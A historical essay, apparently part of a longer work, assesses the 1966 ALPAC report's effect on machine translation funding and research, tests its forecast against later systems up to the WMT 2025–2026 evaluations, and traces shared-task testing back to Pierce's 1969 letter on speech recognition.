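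## Did the report end machine translation research in the United States?

### What the committee recommended

ALPAC did not tell the government to stop paying for research on machine translation. Its one page of recommendations named two areas that deserved money. The first was computational linguistics, including work on parsing (finding the grammatical structure of a sentence), meaning and statistics. The committee put "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without" under the same heading. It wanted people who knew modern linguistics to judge research proposals in this area on their scientific merit.

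The second area was the improvement of translation, with nine lines of work:

1. practical methods of evaluating translations
2. ways to speed up human translation
3. the quality and cost of different sources of translations
4. what readers do with translations, to avoid producing any that nobody reads
5. the causes of delay, and ways to remove them
6. the relative speed and cost of different kinds of machine-aided translation
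7. the use of existing mechanized editing and production methods
8. the translation process as a whole
9. reference works for translators, including glossaries that researchers had built for machine translation

None of the committee's nine recommendations for improving translation would have made a computer translate better. The committee said it could not judge how much the government should spend on improving translation, but wanted the money to go to "important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". An earlier chapter had said it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", as long as nobody expected practical translation to improve in the foreseeable future. An official at the National Science Foundation could take that as permission to keep funding machine translation as linguistics, but it would have given an Air Force official who had to justify spending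 by its practical results no reason to continue.

### The letter at the front

Before the report came out, there was a fear at the Academy that, "read in isolation", it might end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the committee that had reviewed the report, the Committee on Science and Public Policy, described this fear in a letter to the Academy's president on 27 July 1966. Pierce had responded to it by writing a separate statement of what computational linguistics needed. The Academy printed Brooks's letter, with long extracts from Pierce's statement, at the front of the report.

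Brooks mentioned in passing in his letter that the report recommended reducing support "aimed at relatively short-term goals in translation". On the recommendations page, the committee recommended nearly the opposite, that translation money go to short-range goals. Brooks probably meant the machine translation projects that had promised quick results. But anyone who began with his letter read of a cut that the committee's recommendations never spelled out.

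Pierce compared the new linguistics to particle physics and said its tools cost far less than accelerators. He thought some of the work had to be done on a large scale, because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Reasonably large-scale work at one institution would cost $600,000 or $700,000 a year, and four or five such centres would need $2.5 to $3 million. The Foundation had awarded a total of about $1.7 million to the groups on ALPAC's list in fiscal 1964, the year it gave them the most. Brooks's committee passed the estimate on without weighing it against the Foundation's other programmes.

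The Foundation acted on the principle within four months of the report. According to *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* (Titus, 1967), its Office of Science Information Service dropped all direct support of machine translation, and its Division of Social Sciences took over computational linguistics. The division had already renewed a grammar project at the University of Pennsylvania for two years, and one of its officials expected new proposals from researchers who had not known that the Foundation paid for such work.

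Computational linguistics probably never got the $2.5 million a year that Pierce had proposed, as there is no sign that the money followed. Titus doubted that the country had enough computational linguists to staff four or five large centres. *Machine Translation* (1975), in the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, also describes a wave of anti-science feeling in government at the time, which sharply reduced the Defense Department's support for basic research and pushed the Foundation towards applied work. The field did keep a sponsor, which had been Brooks's concern.

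### Replies to the committee

The press treated the report as a victory for human translators over the computer. Researchers and the officials who funded them were angrier. On 24 January 1967, a group of government research administrators met in Washington to discuss the damage, and Titus reported their two main objections.

The administrators first denied that the country had a surplus of translators. Of the 500 or so ALPAC found on the Employment Service's Washington rolls in 1964, some were freelancers who could not take a full-time job, some were immigrants on visitors' visas, and others were bilingual people who had never been tested on translating technical documents. The service had also sought out translators that year, and when it stopped, its list shrank to a couple of dozen names. The Air Force had advertised two translator jobs nationwide and filled neither. This evidence seriously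 weakens ALPAC's figure of 500, but not its count of the JPRS's contract translators.

Their other objection was that machine translation was already in use at five places around the world. The Oak Ridge laboratory of the Atomic Energy Commission gave its scientists raw output from the Georgetown system. Josselson (1971), in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, reported that the scientists got a translation in a week, or overnight if it was urgent, while an outside agency took four to six weeks. Nearly all the users the laboratory asked were favourable. Oak Ridge was therefore an important counterexample to the two failed attempts that ALPAC knew of, though a small one. Its computer translated about 200,000 words a year, which the Air Force's system could do in two days.

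Titus thought the two sides disagreed because they were looking at different information. The administrators knew their projects as they stood in 1967, while the newest Air Force translation that ALPAC had examined dated from late 1964. He called this the report's basic weakness, but he mistakenly believed that the committee had finished in July 1966, the date of Brooks's letter. Pierce had submitted the report eleven months earlier, so the Academy was responsible for more than half of the delay.

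The fiercest reply came from Zbigniew Pankowicz, who ran the Air Force's translation research programme at its Rome Air Development Center in New York State. Writing in his own name, in a memorandum that Josselson quotes, he made six charges: factual errors caused by poor analysis, hostility to machine translation, outdated figures, estimates distorted in favour of human translation, concealment of favourable data, and the deliberate omission of experts who disagreed.

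Several of these charges are justified, since the committee made errors in its arithmetic and its main text left out results that favoured postediting. The charge of deliberate distortion is harder to support, because some of the errors favoured machine translation. The committee also printed a letter in which Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, said he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, although he agreed that raw output was useless at present. Pankowicz was also defending his own programme, and he told Titus that he could not remember a year in the field without some controversy.

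Friedrich Krollmann's criticism is more surprising, because he directed the West German translation service whose glossaries ALPAC had praised highly. Josselson reports his complaint that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of machine translation, and that samples of output filled more than half of those six. That count is a little unfair, since several appendices also deal with machine output. Krollmann's stronger point was that comparing machine and human translation on quality and price misses much of the machine's value if machine translation is meant to pass on essential information quickly and human translation to give a full and polished text.

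### Twenty million dollars

The report's most quoted number is the $20 million that the government spent over ten years on "machine translation and closely related subjects". ALPAC's list adds up to $19,806,696. The table groups this spending by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June, and assigns the Foundation's and the CIA's grants to years by their dates. Its figures are in thousands of dollars.

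| Fiscal year | Air Force | National Science Foundation | CIA | Army and Navy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 4,800 | 1,368 | 188 | 824 | 7,180 |
| 1961 | 927 | 700 | 439 | 275 | 2,341 |
| 1962 | 561 | 1,060 | 438 | 185 | 2,244 |
| 1963 | 600 | 1,212 | 250 | 305 | 2,367 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 1,707 | 0 | 380 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 538 | 0 | 325 | 1,543 |
| All years | 9,613 | 6,585 | 1,315 | 2,294 | 19,807 |

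The total leaves out $325,000 that the CIA passed through the Foundation, but it includes money that had little to do with machine translation in the United States. Hutchins subtracts $35,033 for three conferences, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's group at Pennsylvania, which studied grammar. These deductions total about $1.56 million and leave $18.2 million.

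Hutchins nevertheless concludes that American research on machine translation received closer to $12 or $13 million. The rest of the reduction comes from the Air Force grants, which ALPAC listed as yearly sums without naming the recipients. Hutchins thinks perhaps up to two thirds of this money paid for computer equipment. His estimate requires a share between 55 and 65 percent, close to the top of his range. If only a third went to equipment, research received about $15 million.

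The higher total is appropriate for measuring what the whole effort cost sponsors, because the Air Force's equipment included a machine that IBM had built for translating. The lower total is appropriate for judging how much money researchers had wasted. ALPAC's wording was accurate, but people who repeated the number often left out "and closely related subjects".

### Twelve research groups

If sponsors and researchers were already giving up before 1966, the report can have caused only part of the decline. Josselson traced what became of twelve American groups that were active around 1960. The table combines his account with those of Hutchins and Titus.

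| Group | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Stopped in 1962 | |
| University of Michigan | Stopped in 1962 | |
| National Bureau of Standards | Stopped in 1964 | |
| Harvard | Ended its translation project by 1964, turned to models of language | |
| MIT | Stopped in 1965, when Yngve had a new grant at Chicago | |
| RAND | Turned to general linguistics about 1963 | Still had Air Force work in 1967 |
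| Pennsylvania | Studied grammar, not translation | Foundation renewed its grant |
| Georgetown | Lost its funding in 1963, resumed research in 1965 | Still at work around 1970 |
| Bunker-Ramo | Had an experimental Russian-English system | Still had Air Force work in 1967 |
| Berkeley | Worked on Russian and Chinese | Still working on Chinese around 1970 |
| Wayne State | Worked on Russian | Continued until 1972 |
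| Texas | Worked mainly on German | Continued until 1975, restarted in 1978 with money from Siemens |

Five of the twelve projects in the table had stopped before the report came out, and two more were working on something else. The other five were still trying to translate by computer, and all of them continued afterwards, two for six years or more. No university project in the table closed in the year after publication.

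Despite the closures, total yearly funding was almost level from 1961 to 1963 and then jumped. As the Air Force and the CIA spent less, the Foundation spent more, and much of its money went to groups that were moving from translation to the study of language. By 1964 many researchers had given up on practical translation, but the sponsors were still paying them. The report's recommendation that the government support linguistics "as science" therefore largely described what researchers at Harvard, RAND and Pennsylvania were already doing.

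The sharp drop in fiscal 1965 may not have been a retreat by the sponsors. ALPAC does not say whether the 1965 figures cover the whole year. The last grant on its list is dated 11 June 1965, and the Foundation made many of its awards at the end of June. Between 12 and 30 June 1964 it awarded $707,000. The same amount in late June 1965 would still have left its total about a quarter lower than the year before, though some of the large 1964 grants may have covered two years. The Air Force's figure for 1965 is lower than for 1964 but higher than for 1962 or 1963, so 1964 may have been the exception. Its translation service became fully operational in 1964, and ALPAC warned that the totals depended on how far each sponsor counted the cost of running it.

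### Four sponsors, four answers

The sponsors reacted differently, and the report explains only some of what they did.

The report cannot have caused the CIA's withdrawal from Georgetown, because the agency's last listed payment covered the period to March 1963, more than a year before the committee first met. Titus heard in Washington that the CIA agreed with the report, but nobody outside the agency could confirm this.

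The report's effect is clearest at the Foundation, which ended its direct support for machine translation afterward. The Foundation was one of the three agencies that had asked for the committee's advice, but it did not wait for that advice before making grants. It awarded nearly $1.3 million in June 1964, two months after the committee's first meeting. It might have changed course eventually without the report, but nothing in its grants suggests that it was about to leave the field.

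The Air Force continued to fund machine translation after the report. In early 1967 it was paying for work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, Texas, RAND and Informatics, and its programme had hardly changed. The Rome centre also paid for an English-Vietnamese system, demonstrated in 1970, and for the study reported in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971), with Pankowicz as project engineer. In 1970 the Air Force adopted Peter Toma's Systran. Hutchins presumes that an earlier program of Toma's had produced the sample with "sea SVINKI" in ALPAC's report. The Air Force, which had provided nearly half of the $20 million, thus rejected the committee's advice to rely on the JPRS.

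But Air Force officials had a harder time. One defence spokesman told Titus that articles in trade magazines had created "a climate of opinion" that burdened anyone trying to justify machine translation to his superiors. Army officials said the report had affected them little, so the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science overstates the case slightly when it describes Pankowicz as the only man in an American sponsoring agency who stood firm during a "panic flight". The Navy was considering cuts to language processing, but Congress was pressing it to cut research of every kind, and it might have made those cuts without ALPAC.

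### Killed, or already dying?

Many historians and participants have blamed the report for ending machine translation research in the United States. In *Out of the Shadows*, Hutchins (1990) wrote that it effectively ended projects there and influenced funding throughout the world. In his later article on ALPAC, he thought that people could exaggerate its impact, pointing to projects that had ended before it and others that survived it.

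Disillusion with machine translation had set in before 1966. Oettinger (1963), writing the year before he joined the committee, described the field's progress as "considerable but unspectacular" and complained that publicity had created false expectations that research had not met. Businesses were losing interest too. Itek, which Gilbert King had joined after IBM, opened a translation service in New York and closed it within months. IBM, which had built four translating machines, moved to smaller and more academic research on language.

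Researchers had also set themselves a standard that they could not meet. According to Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, most of them assumed that the goal was fully automatic translation as good as a person's. They gave almost no serious thought to the economic use of imperfect output and neglected what professional translators knew. By the mid-1960s the field had failed by its own criteria, and on this view ALPAC mostly reported that failure.

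Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, took a position between the two. He thought the report had led to the virtual elimination of government support and that its conclusion was not strictly justified, since scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom preferred machine translation when they had the choice. But he also called the cut "timely", because the existing programmes had largely exhausted what was then possible. If Troike was right, an extra few million dollars in 1967 would have achieved little, though it would have kept more groups together until better computers and methods arrived.

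The evidence suggests that the report ended the Foundation's funding and discouraged new projects in a field that was already shrinking. It did not close the groups that were still working, and it cannot explain why half of the earlier ones had stopped or moved on. It probably had more effect over the next fifteen years, when researchers who might have returned to the subject would have had to overcome the Academy's verdict before anyone looked at their proposals.

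### What other countries did

Other countries provide a rough test of how much the report contributed to the American decline. Their researchers faced the same linguistic problems and read the report's conclusions. If technical failure alone had caused the decline, the field should have shrunk everywhere.

The report did not end machine translation research in the United States. Canada's National Research Council began funding a project on English-French translation at the University of Montreal in 1966, the year the report came out. Josselson also lists a French group at Grenoble, four in Japan, and others in Belgium, Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. None of the newer research groups he describes was American, though he left some out because he had no information about them. An institute for patent information in Moscow had been developing a system since 1964 to translate the US Patent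 Office's weekly gazette into Russian.

The report did worry sponsors in Europe. Someone whom Titus could not identify sent press releases based on it to Germany, France and Italy. The releases delayed at least one contract by a month, until five or six research centres looked at them and dismissed them as "not objective". According to the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, several governments reassessed their research, but most continued it.

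Soviet researchers were also disappointed by machine translation, but the Soviets drew the opposite policy from much the same technical record as the Americans. Josselson quotes a Soviet survey that called it an illusion to think of machine translation as an engineering problem already solved in principle. But a Soviet journal that reviewed ALPAC's report argued that its findings might suit American conditions but did not apply to the Soviet Union. The linguists Kulagina, Mel'chuk and Rozentsveig went further and argued that poor practical results were a reason to do more research, especially exploratory research.

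The comparison does not isolate the effect of the report, because these countries also needed translation more. Canada had two official languages, and Soviet and Japanese engineers had to read English. Some foreign projects also ended. Britain's National Physical Laboratory finished its Russian-English research after 34 readers had judged the raw translations of 19 papers. The majority verdict was roughly "mostly good enough, with a few obscurities", and the laboratory was considering a larger test to decide whether a translation service would be viable. The comparison does show that the state of the technology in 1966 did not force governments to stop supporting research.

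### A subject to keep quiet about

The damage to the field's reputation outlasted most of the budget cuts. The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, which American researchers had founded in 1962, dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968 and discontinued its journal two years later. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was "almost shameful", and that people kept stating as fact that it had failed. Many of them were repeating a harsher judgment than the report's, which had left room for scientific research and admitted that nobody could rule out sudden success.

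Meanwhile, people kept using machine translation. Slocum (1984) found it paradoxical that government agencies in the United States and abroad still relied on it, which was their only way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. Private companies were selling systems based on the 1960s methods that ALPAC had condemned. Yet Slocum wrote that the field's general disrepute had made its third decade remarkably quiet. The bad reputation thus discouraged research more than use, since agencies that needed Russian documents translated could judge the output for themselves.

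Researchers worried that there would be another ALPAC report. At a computational linguistics conference in 1984, Margaret King of the University of Geneva introduced a panel on the possibility. Her paper, *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due?* (King, 1984), recalled how enthusiasm after the war had led to heavy funding and unrealistic expectations. The worry made sense because money was returning in Europe and Japan, and a new round of promises might lead to a new committee.

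In 1989 Japan's electronics industry association published a survey of machine translation in the country. According to its title, the survey was written in light of ALPAC's considerations and recommendations. Twenty-three years after the ALPAC report, the Japanese industry still felt it had to explain why it needed machine translation. At about the same time, the US Defense Department began funding a new programme of machine translation research, and it tested the systems regularly from the start.

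## Was it right that no useful machine translation was in prospect?

### Two forecasts in one report

ALPAC stated its forecast three times. In its chapter on the state of the field, it wrote that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It later admitted in the same chapter that nobody could rule out sudden or quick success, but called this "very unlikely". It made its most sweeping forecast in the chapter on improving translation, where it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

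Victor Yngve of MIT made a different forecast in the letter that the committee printed. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but he wrote that researchers still lacked much basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would have it. The committee did not take up his argument that fully automatic translation, if it was possible at all, would become economical because computers were improving so quickly.

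The committee also quoted a 1964 paper in which Yngve called the obstacle a "semantic barrier". He thought a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text, and he wrote that some researchers were "pressing forward undaunted". The committee borrowed that last phrase when it endorsed further work for the sake of science.

The two forecasts are compatible. Yngve expected success at an unknown date, and the committee expected none soon or at any predictable date. But the committee judged machine translation by its promise of early savings, and by that test success at an unknown date did not count.

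The committee's final wording is almost impossible to refute if taken literally, because even a breakthrough in 1967 would not have shown that anyone could have predicted it in 1966. Most readers took the wording to mean that useful machine translation was not coming, so the forecast has to be judged in that sense too.

### Useful to whom?

The committee never said how good a translation had to be to count as useful. It described the field's practical goal as English that was accurate, readable and "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". By that standard, the raw output of 1965 was useless, as was everything the field produced for decades afterwards. But elsewhere the committee held that quality should match the requester's needs, and a reader who only wants to know what an article is about needs a much less polished translation.

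Some readers were already satisfied with raw machine output, including many scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom. Most of Pfafflin's engineers were too, and thought it good enough for deciding whether to order a better translation.

This evidence is limited, because a laboratory that surveys the users of its own service misses the people who tried it once and gave up. But Euratom went on using the Georgetown system until the mid-1970s, which would be hard to explain if its scientists could not use the output. The committee should at least have written that raw output was useful to a small number of specialists who valued speed.

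### Systran and the weather bulletins

The first systems to succeed after 1966 used the methods that ALPAC had examined, and they succeeded by accepting lower quality or easier texts.

Peter Toma's Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970, translated with hand-written rules and large dictionaries. Toma kept the dictionaries separate from the programs that analysed sentences, so staff could correct a bad translation by adding an entry for a word or phrase. The system also printed something for every sentence, even when its analysis failed. That suited intelligence analysts, who could learn more from a clumsy translation than from none. Systran improved through years of corrections, and each new pair of languages took years more.

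Canada's Météo system, which went into daily service in 1977, translated only weather bulletins, from English into French. Its dictionary had about 1,500 entries, many of them place names. Bulletins are short and repetitive and use few kinds of sentence. A word that has several meanings in English usually has only one in a forecast, so the problem Bar-Hillel had illustrated with "The box was in the pen" hardly arose. The program passed any sentence it could not analyse, about one in five at first, to a human translator. People found translating bulletins so monotonous that few stayed in the job for long, so the system also met a need.

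The committee was wrong about texts that are naturally simple. It had dismissed good machine output from simple text because it was thinking of demonstrations like the one in 1954, where the researchers chose the sentences. Météo's sentences were simple because meteorologists write that way, and Canada had to publish them in two languages every day.

Such texts turned out to be rare. The same group at the University of Montreal spent several years on a system for aircraft maintenance manuals, which have a much larger vocabulary and long strings of nouns. The project ended in 1981, after tests showed that correcting the system's output cost more than human translation.

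### Learning from translated text

In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and their colleagues at IBM stopped writing rules. They had worked on speech recognition, where programs that learned probabilities from recordings had beaten programs built on linguists' knowledge. For translation, they used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which the government publishes in both English and French.

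Their method treats translation as a guess about probabilities. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that gives the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, P(e), is the probability of e as a piece of English, which the program estimates from English text alone. It is higher for sentences with natural word order and common phrases. The second, P(f | e), is the probability that a translator given e would write f. It is higher for English sentences with the right meaning.

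The program isn't given the word translations it needs to estimate the second factor, so it starts by assuming that every French word in a sentence is equally likely to translate any English word in the matching sentence. It then counts how often words appear in matching sentences. The French *maison* often appears opposite sentences that contain "house", while *la* also appears opposite many sentences that don't. The program raises the probability that *maison* means "house", counts again with the new probabilities, and repeats this until they stop changing much. IBM's researchers trained their models on about 1.8 million pairs of sentences.

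The statistical approach worked because a large collection of translations contains thousands of small facts about usage that no linguist would think to write down. It also made new languages cheaper to add, as long as enough translated text existed. In the US Defense Department's 1994 tests, IBM's system was more fluent than Systran but less faithful to the original. Around 2003 researchers began to translate short phrases instead of single words, which improved word choice and local word order. Google, which had used Systran for most languages, switched to its own statistical system in 2007.

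Statistical systems still built translations from fragments. They often lost agreement between distant words and did badly with languages whose word order is very different from that of English, such as Japanese.

### Neural networks and language models

From 2014 several groups trained a single neural network to do the whole translation. The network turns the words of the source sentence into lists of numbers, then writes the translation one word at a time. Each choice depends on the entire source sentence and the words already written, which is the main reason the output reads so much more smoothly. The first versions compressed the source sentence into one fixed list of numbers and did poorly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this with attention, a mechanism that gives new weights to the source words each time the network writes a word.

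Google put a neural system into service in 2016. Human raters found that it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the company's phrase-based system on simple, isolated sentences. In 2017 a Google team designed the transformer, a network built around attention, and tested it first on translation. It became the basis of large language models, which learn to predict text and can translate because their training material includes many languages and many translations. These models also learn much about the world, so they come close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel called chimerical.

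Recent systems use language models to check their own work. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the University of Amsterdam. A language model drafts a translation and refines it several times to produce several candidates. Separate runs of language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one that wins the most comparisons becomes the translation.

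### How good is machine translation now?

The best regular evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers enter their systems in a yearly test on new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report results for 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. People judged the translations in 16 language pairs, mostly from English into languages such as Chinese, Russian, Icelandic, Bhojpuri and Maasai. The texts were news, fiction, social media posts, dialogues, school exercises and transcripts of online videos. Where they had enough material, the organizers chose documents that a program had predicted would be hard to translate.

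Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 14 language pairs. The organizers also had professional agencies translate the texts for 15 of the pairs, and the judges scored these human translations by the same standard as the machine translations. At least one system scored significantly higher than the human translation in all but six of these pairs. The result varied with who judged the pairs.

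| Judges | Language pairs | Pairs with the human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators and linguists | English to Chinese, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | 5 of 6 |
| Linguists, researchers and students in Prague | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian | 0 of 3 |
| Paid bilingual crowd workers | English to Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | 1 of 6 |

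Perhaps professionals notice virtues in a human translation, or faults in a machine's, that other bilingual people miss. But the languages differ as well as the judges. Estonian and Icelandic have relatively few speakers and little text to learn from, so machines may translate into them less well. In Icelandic the human translation beat Gemini by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The quality of the human work also varied, because a different sponsor hired the agency for each language pair. Tom Kocmi, one of the organizers, told Slator's podcast that human translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure, and that claims that machines have matched human translators are unreliable.

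Difficult texts seem to have restored some of the human lead. *REBEAL* (2026) reports how human translations ranked in earlier WMT tests that used detailed error marking. They ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but second, sixth, eighth and ninth in 2024. Judges marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the segments in these translations, depending on the language pair.

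Human translators did better at the 2026 conference, held in Budapest in October. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated the scores for 16 language pairs and 44 systems from the judgments that the organizers released. Human translation from scratch came first. Machine output that people had corrected came eighth when scores were averaged by passage and second when they were averaged by document. An automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead ranked corrected machine output first and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table.

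The overall 2026 ranking calls for caution because human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs, so the human and machine averages come from different sets of languages and texts. The scores suggest that the human lead comes from documents with a video or screenshots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on those, but 88.6 on text-only documents. Human translators working from scratch averaged 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else.

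Speech was also the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because automatic transcripts contain errors. Human translators had an advantage for some languages, since those working from Czech watched the videos and corrected the transcripts before translating.

Some systems still fail outright on languages with little text online. The highest average score for Maasai in 2025 was 11.5 out of 100. Judges agreed with one another less on Maasai than on any other language, so the exact figure means little, but no system came close to a usable translation. In 2026 Kanojia and colleagues collected translations from seven models and used an automatic measure to choose the best. Of the 198 documents it chose for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in fluent Russian. Another 63 of the documents it chose for Belarusian were also in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian.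 A reader who knows neither language could easily mistake fluent Russian for Kazakh, whereas an analyst in 1965 could at least see that "gray-fineness" was an error.

In 2025, even the strongest systems had trouble with specialist terms, nonstandard writing and grammatical gender. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but the best single system often scored below 90.

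None of this directly tests what ALPAC cared about, because the texts in these two years did not include scientific articles and no language pair in 2025 translated into English. Both omissions probably make machine translation look worse than it would for the committee's purpose, since language models learn from far more English than any other language, and scientific prose is more regular than a conversation on social media. The remaining danger is a mistranslated specialist term, which can change a result.

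Yngve was right about the economics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation of the 2025 test texts cost the organizers about $251. By their figures, the texts totaled about 1.2 million words, so the cost was about 21 cents per thousand words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost under three cents per thousand. The FTD had paid $3.21 per thousand words for computer time alone, when a dollar bought about ten times as much.

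### The forecast after 5, 15, 30 and 60 years

In 1971 the committee's forecast looked sound. Systran was translating Russian for the Air Force, but its output was still rough English for readers in a hurry. No system could translate a general scientific article well enough to publish, and no method in sight would have changed that. Money spent on trying to build such a system within five years would have been wasted.

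By 1981 machine translation was useful in the ordinary sense of the word, so the forecast was wrong. Météo was producing public weather bulletins that mostly needed no editing, and the European Commission was using Systran on its own documents. The committee was still right about general text, because the Commission's translators had to correct the output before it could be published. But it was wrong to treat rough translations and systems limited to narrow kinds of text as failures, because people would pay for them.

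The report's forecast still held for polished translation in 1996, thirty years later. Although IBM's researchers had shown that a machine could learn to translate from examples, their system was no better overall than Systran. But rough translation was about to reach millions of people through free web services, which served the casual readers the committee had left out of its calculation.

In 2026 the forecast would be false in every sense for the major languages. Machines translate general text without editing, often as well as a professional under time pressure, and for a negligible price. The committee never claimed to see sixty years ahead, but the forecast's main weakness is that it gave no period at all. Had the committee written that nobody would produce publishable translations of scientific articles within fifteen years, it would have been right, and readers would have known when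 to look at the question again. Because the forecast had no date, people could still repeat it in the 1980s as though it were permanent.

Yngve's forecast has proved more accurate over sixty years, but it was no more useful to a sponsor in 1966. He was right that fully automatic translation would come and that nobody knew when, but he gave no intermediate sign that would have shown whether it was getting closer.

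### What the committee saw and what it missed

Pierce's statement on computational linguistics, which the committee endorsed, contains the most far-sighted idea in the report. He warned that small experiments had been deceptive and argued that researchers discover the true difficulties of language only when they work with a large grammar, a large dictionary and a large corpus (a collection of machine-readable text). Systran's progress depended on the size of its dictionaries, and every later advance on the size of the corpus. Pierce also called the data that linguists had to examine "overwhelming both in quantity and in complexity", and said that computers could help control it.

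The committee, however, expected people to do the learning. It recommended computer methods as tools to help the linguist "discover and state his generalizations" and then check them against text. Linguists would then write better grammars, which might one day improve translation. Nobody on the committee seems to have considered that a program might extract the generalizations itself and store them as probabilities that no linguist could read. Yngve also assumed that people would do the learning when he wrote that the field needed more basic knowledge before it could succeed.

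Warren Weaver had already suggested statistical methods in his 1949 memorandum, which compared translation to breaking a code. Some early groups had tried counting words, but with far too little text. Typing enough text would have been affordable. At the FTD's rate of about $4 per thousand words, a collection the size of IBM's, in both languages, would have cost around $250,000, a little over 1 percent of what the government had spent on the field. The real obstacle was computing power, because IBM's program had to store and repeatedly update probabilities for millions of word pairs, which the machines of 1965 could not do. The committee could reasonably have doubted that anyone would soon try this approach, but it did not identify computing power as the thing to watch, although Yngve noted in his letter how quickly it was growing.

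Learning from data has almost completely replaced hand-written rules where there is enough data. All but one of the teams that entered the 2025 test used language models. Rules are still useful for languages with little text. The 2026 conference programme, as listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a Northern Sámi to English system built from dictionaries and translation rules, and another system that gives language models explicit linguistic knowledge.

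## How did the report change the way the field tests its systems?

ALPAC put practical methods of evaluating translations first on its list for improving translation, and machine translation became an unusually well-tested field. In a chapter for the OECD, Yvette Graham credits the field with establishing evaluation methods that other branches of language processing later adapted. Judges still ask Carroll's two questions, whether a translation is clear and whether it keeps the author's meaning. But sponsors began testing every team's system on the same material only in the 1980s, first in speech recognition. The usual account traces that practice less to the committee than to a letter its chairman wrote three years after the report.

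### Pierce's letter on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce, by then a senior research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. The linguist Mark Liberman (2010) quotes it at length in his obituary of Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote, and he thought the glamour blinded researchers as much as their sponsors.

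His more specific complaint about method was that a typical researcher had a hunch, built an elaborate program around it, and then saw it do very little or fail for obscure reasons. Nobody learned anything certain from this, so he called the work "an experience, not an experiment".

Pierce also thought that general speech recognition was out of reach. People hear only part of what others say and guess the rest, which is why native speakers can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner can't. A machine that could type whatever anyone said would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bar-Hillel had made much the same argument about the box in the pen, and Pierce's has a similar weak step. Pierce had good reason to think that recognition takes knowledge, but he implied that scientists would have to work out that knowledge before engineers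 could build anything useful.

The letter had its clearest effect at Bell Laboratories. According to 古井 (2015), a Japanese retrospective that takes its title, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, from Pierce, the company stopped its research on speech recognition. The work resumed a few years later under Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than ALPAC's report. He writes that most other American companies and universities either kept to very limited problems, such as recognizing single words from one speaker, or stayed out of the field. But two of the field's largest sponsors committed to it within three years of the letter, so the timing does not support a general collapse. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), set up a speech project in 1971, as Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical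 ASR and MT*, and Jelinek joined IBM's effort in 1972.

### The same test for every team

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA and organized it around what is now called the common-task method. DARPA defined a task and gave every team the same recordings to train its program on. It then tested all the programs on the same new recordings, and a neutral body, the government's standards institute, scored them with the same formula. Speech researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of words a program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says ten words and the program mishears one and drops another, the rate is 20 percent.

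In slides for a 2018 talk, *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman presents the method as a point-by-point answer to Pierce. Neutral scoring on shared data protected sponsors against "glamour and deceit". When the results came out, the teams also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another, which gave everyone the "simple, clear, sure knowledge" that Pierce had complained was missing.

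Many researchers said the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method let small groups join in without collecting their own data, and it gave officials a rising curve to show their superiors when there was no successful product. Liberman argues that this kept funding going for decades, during which many small improvements added up.

### ALPAC, the letter or the statistics?

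Kenneth Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, blames both ALPAC and the letter for the funding shortage that Wayne ended. He thinks nobody in America could have funded any other sort of programme at the time. Church and Liberman both took part in these events and were recalling them decades later. Liberman writes only that the agency's aim "seems mainly" to have been to persuade sceptics.

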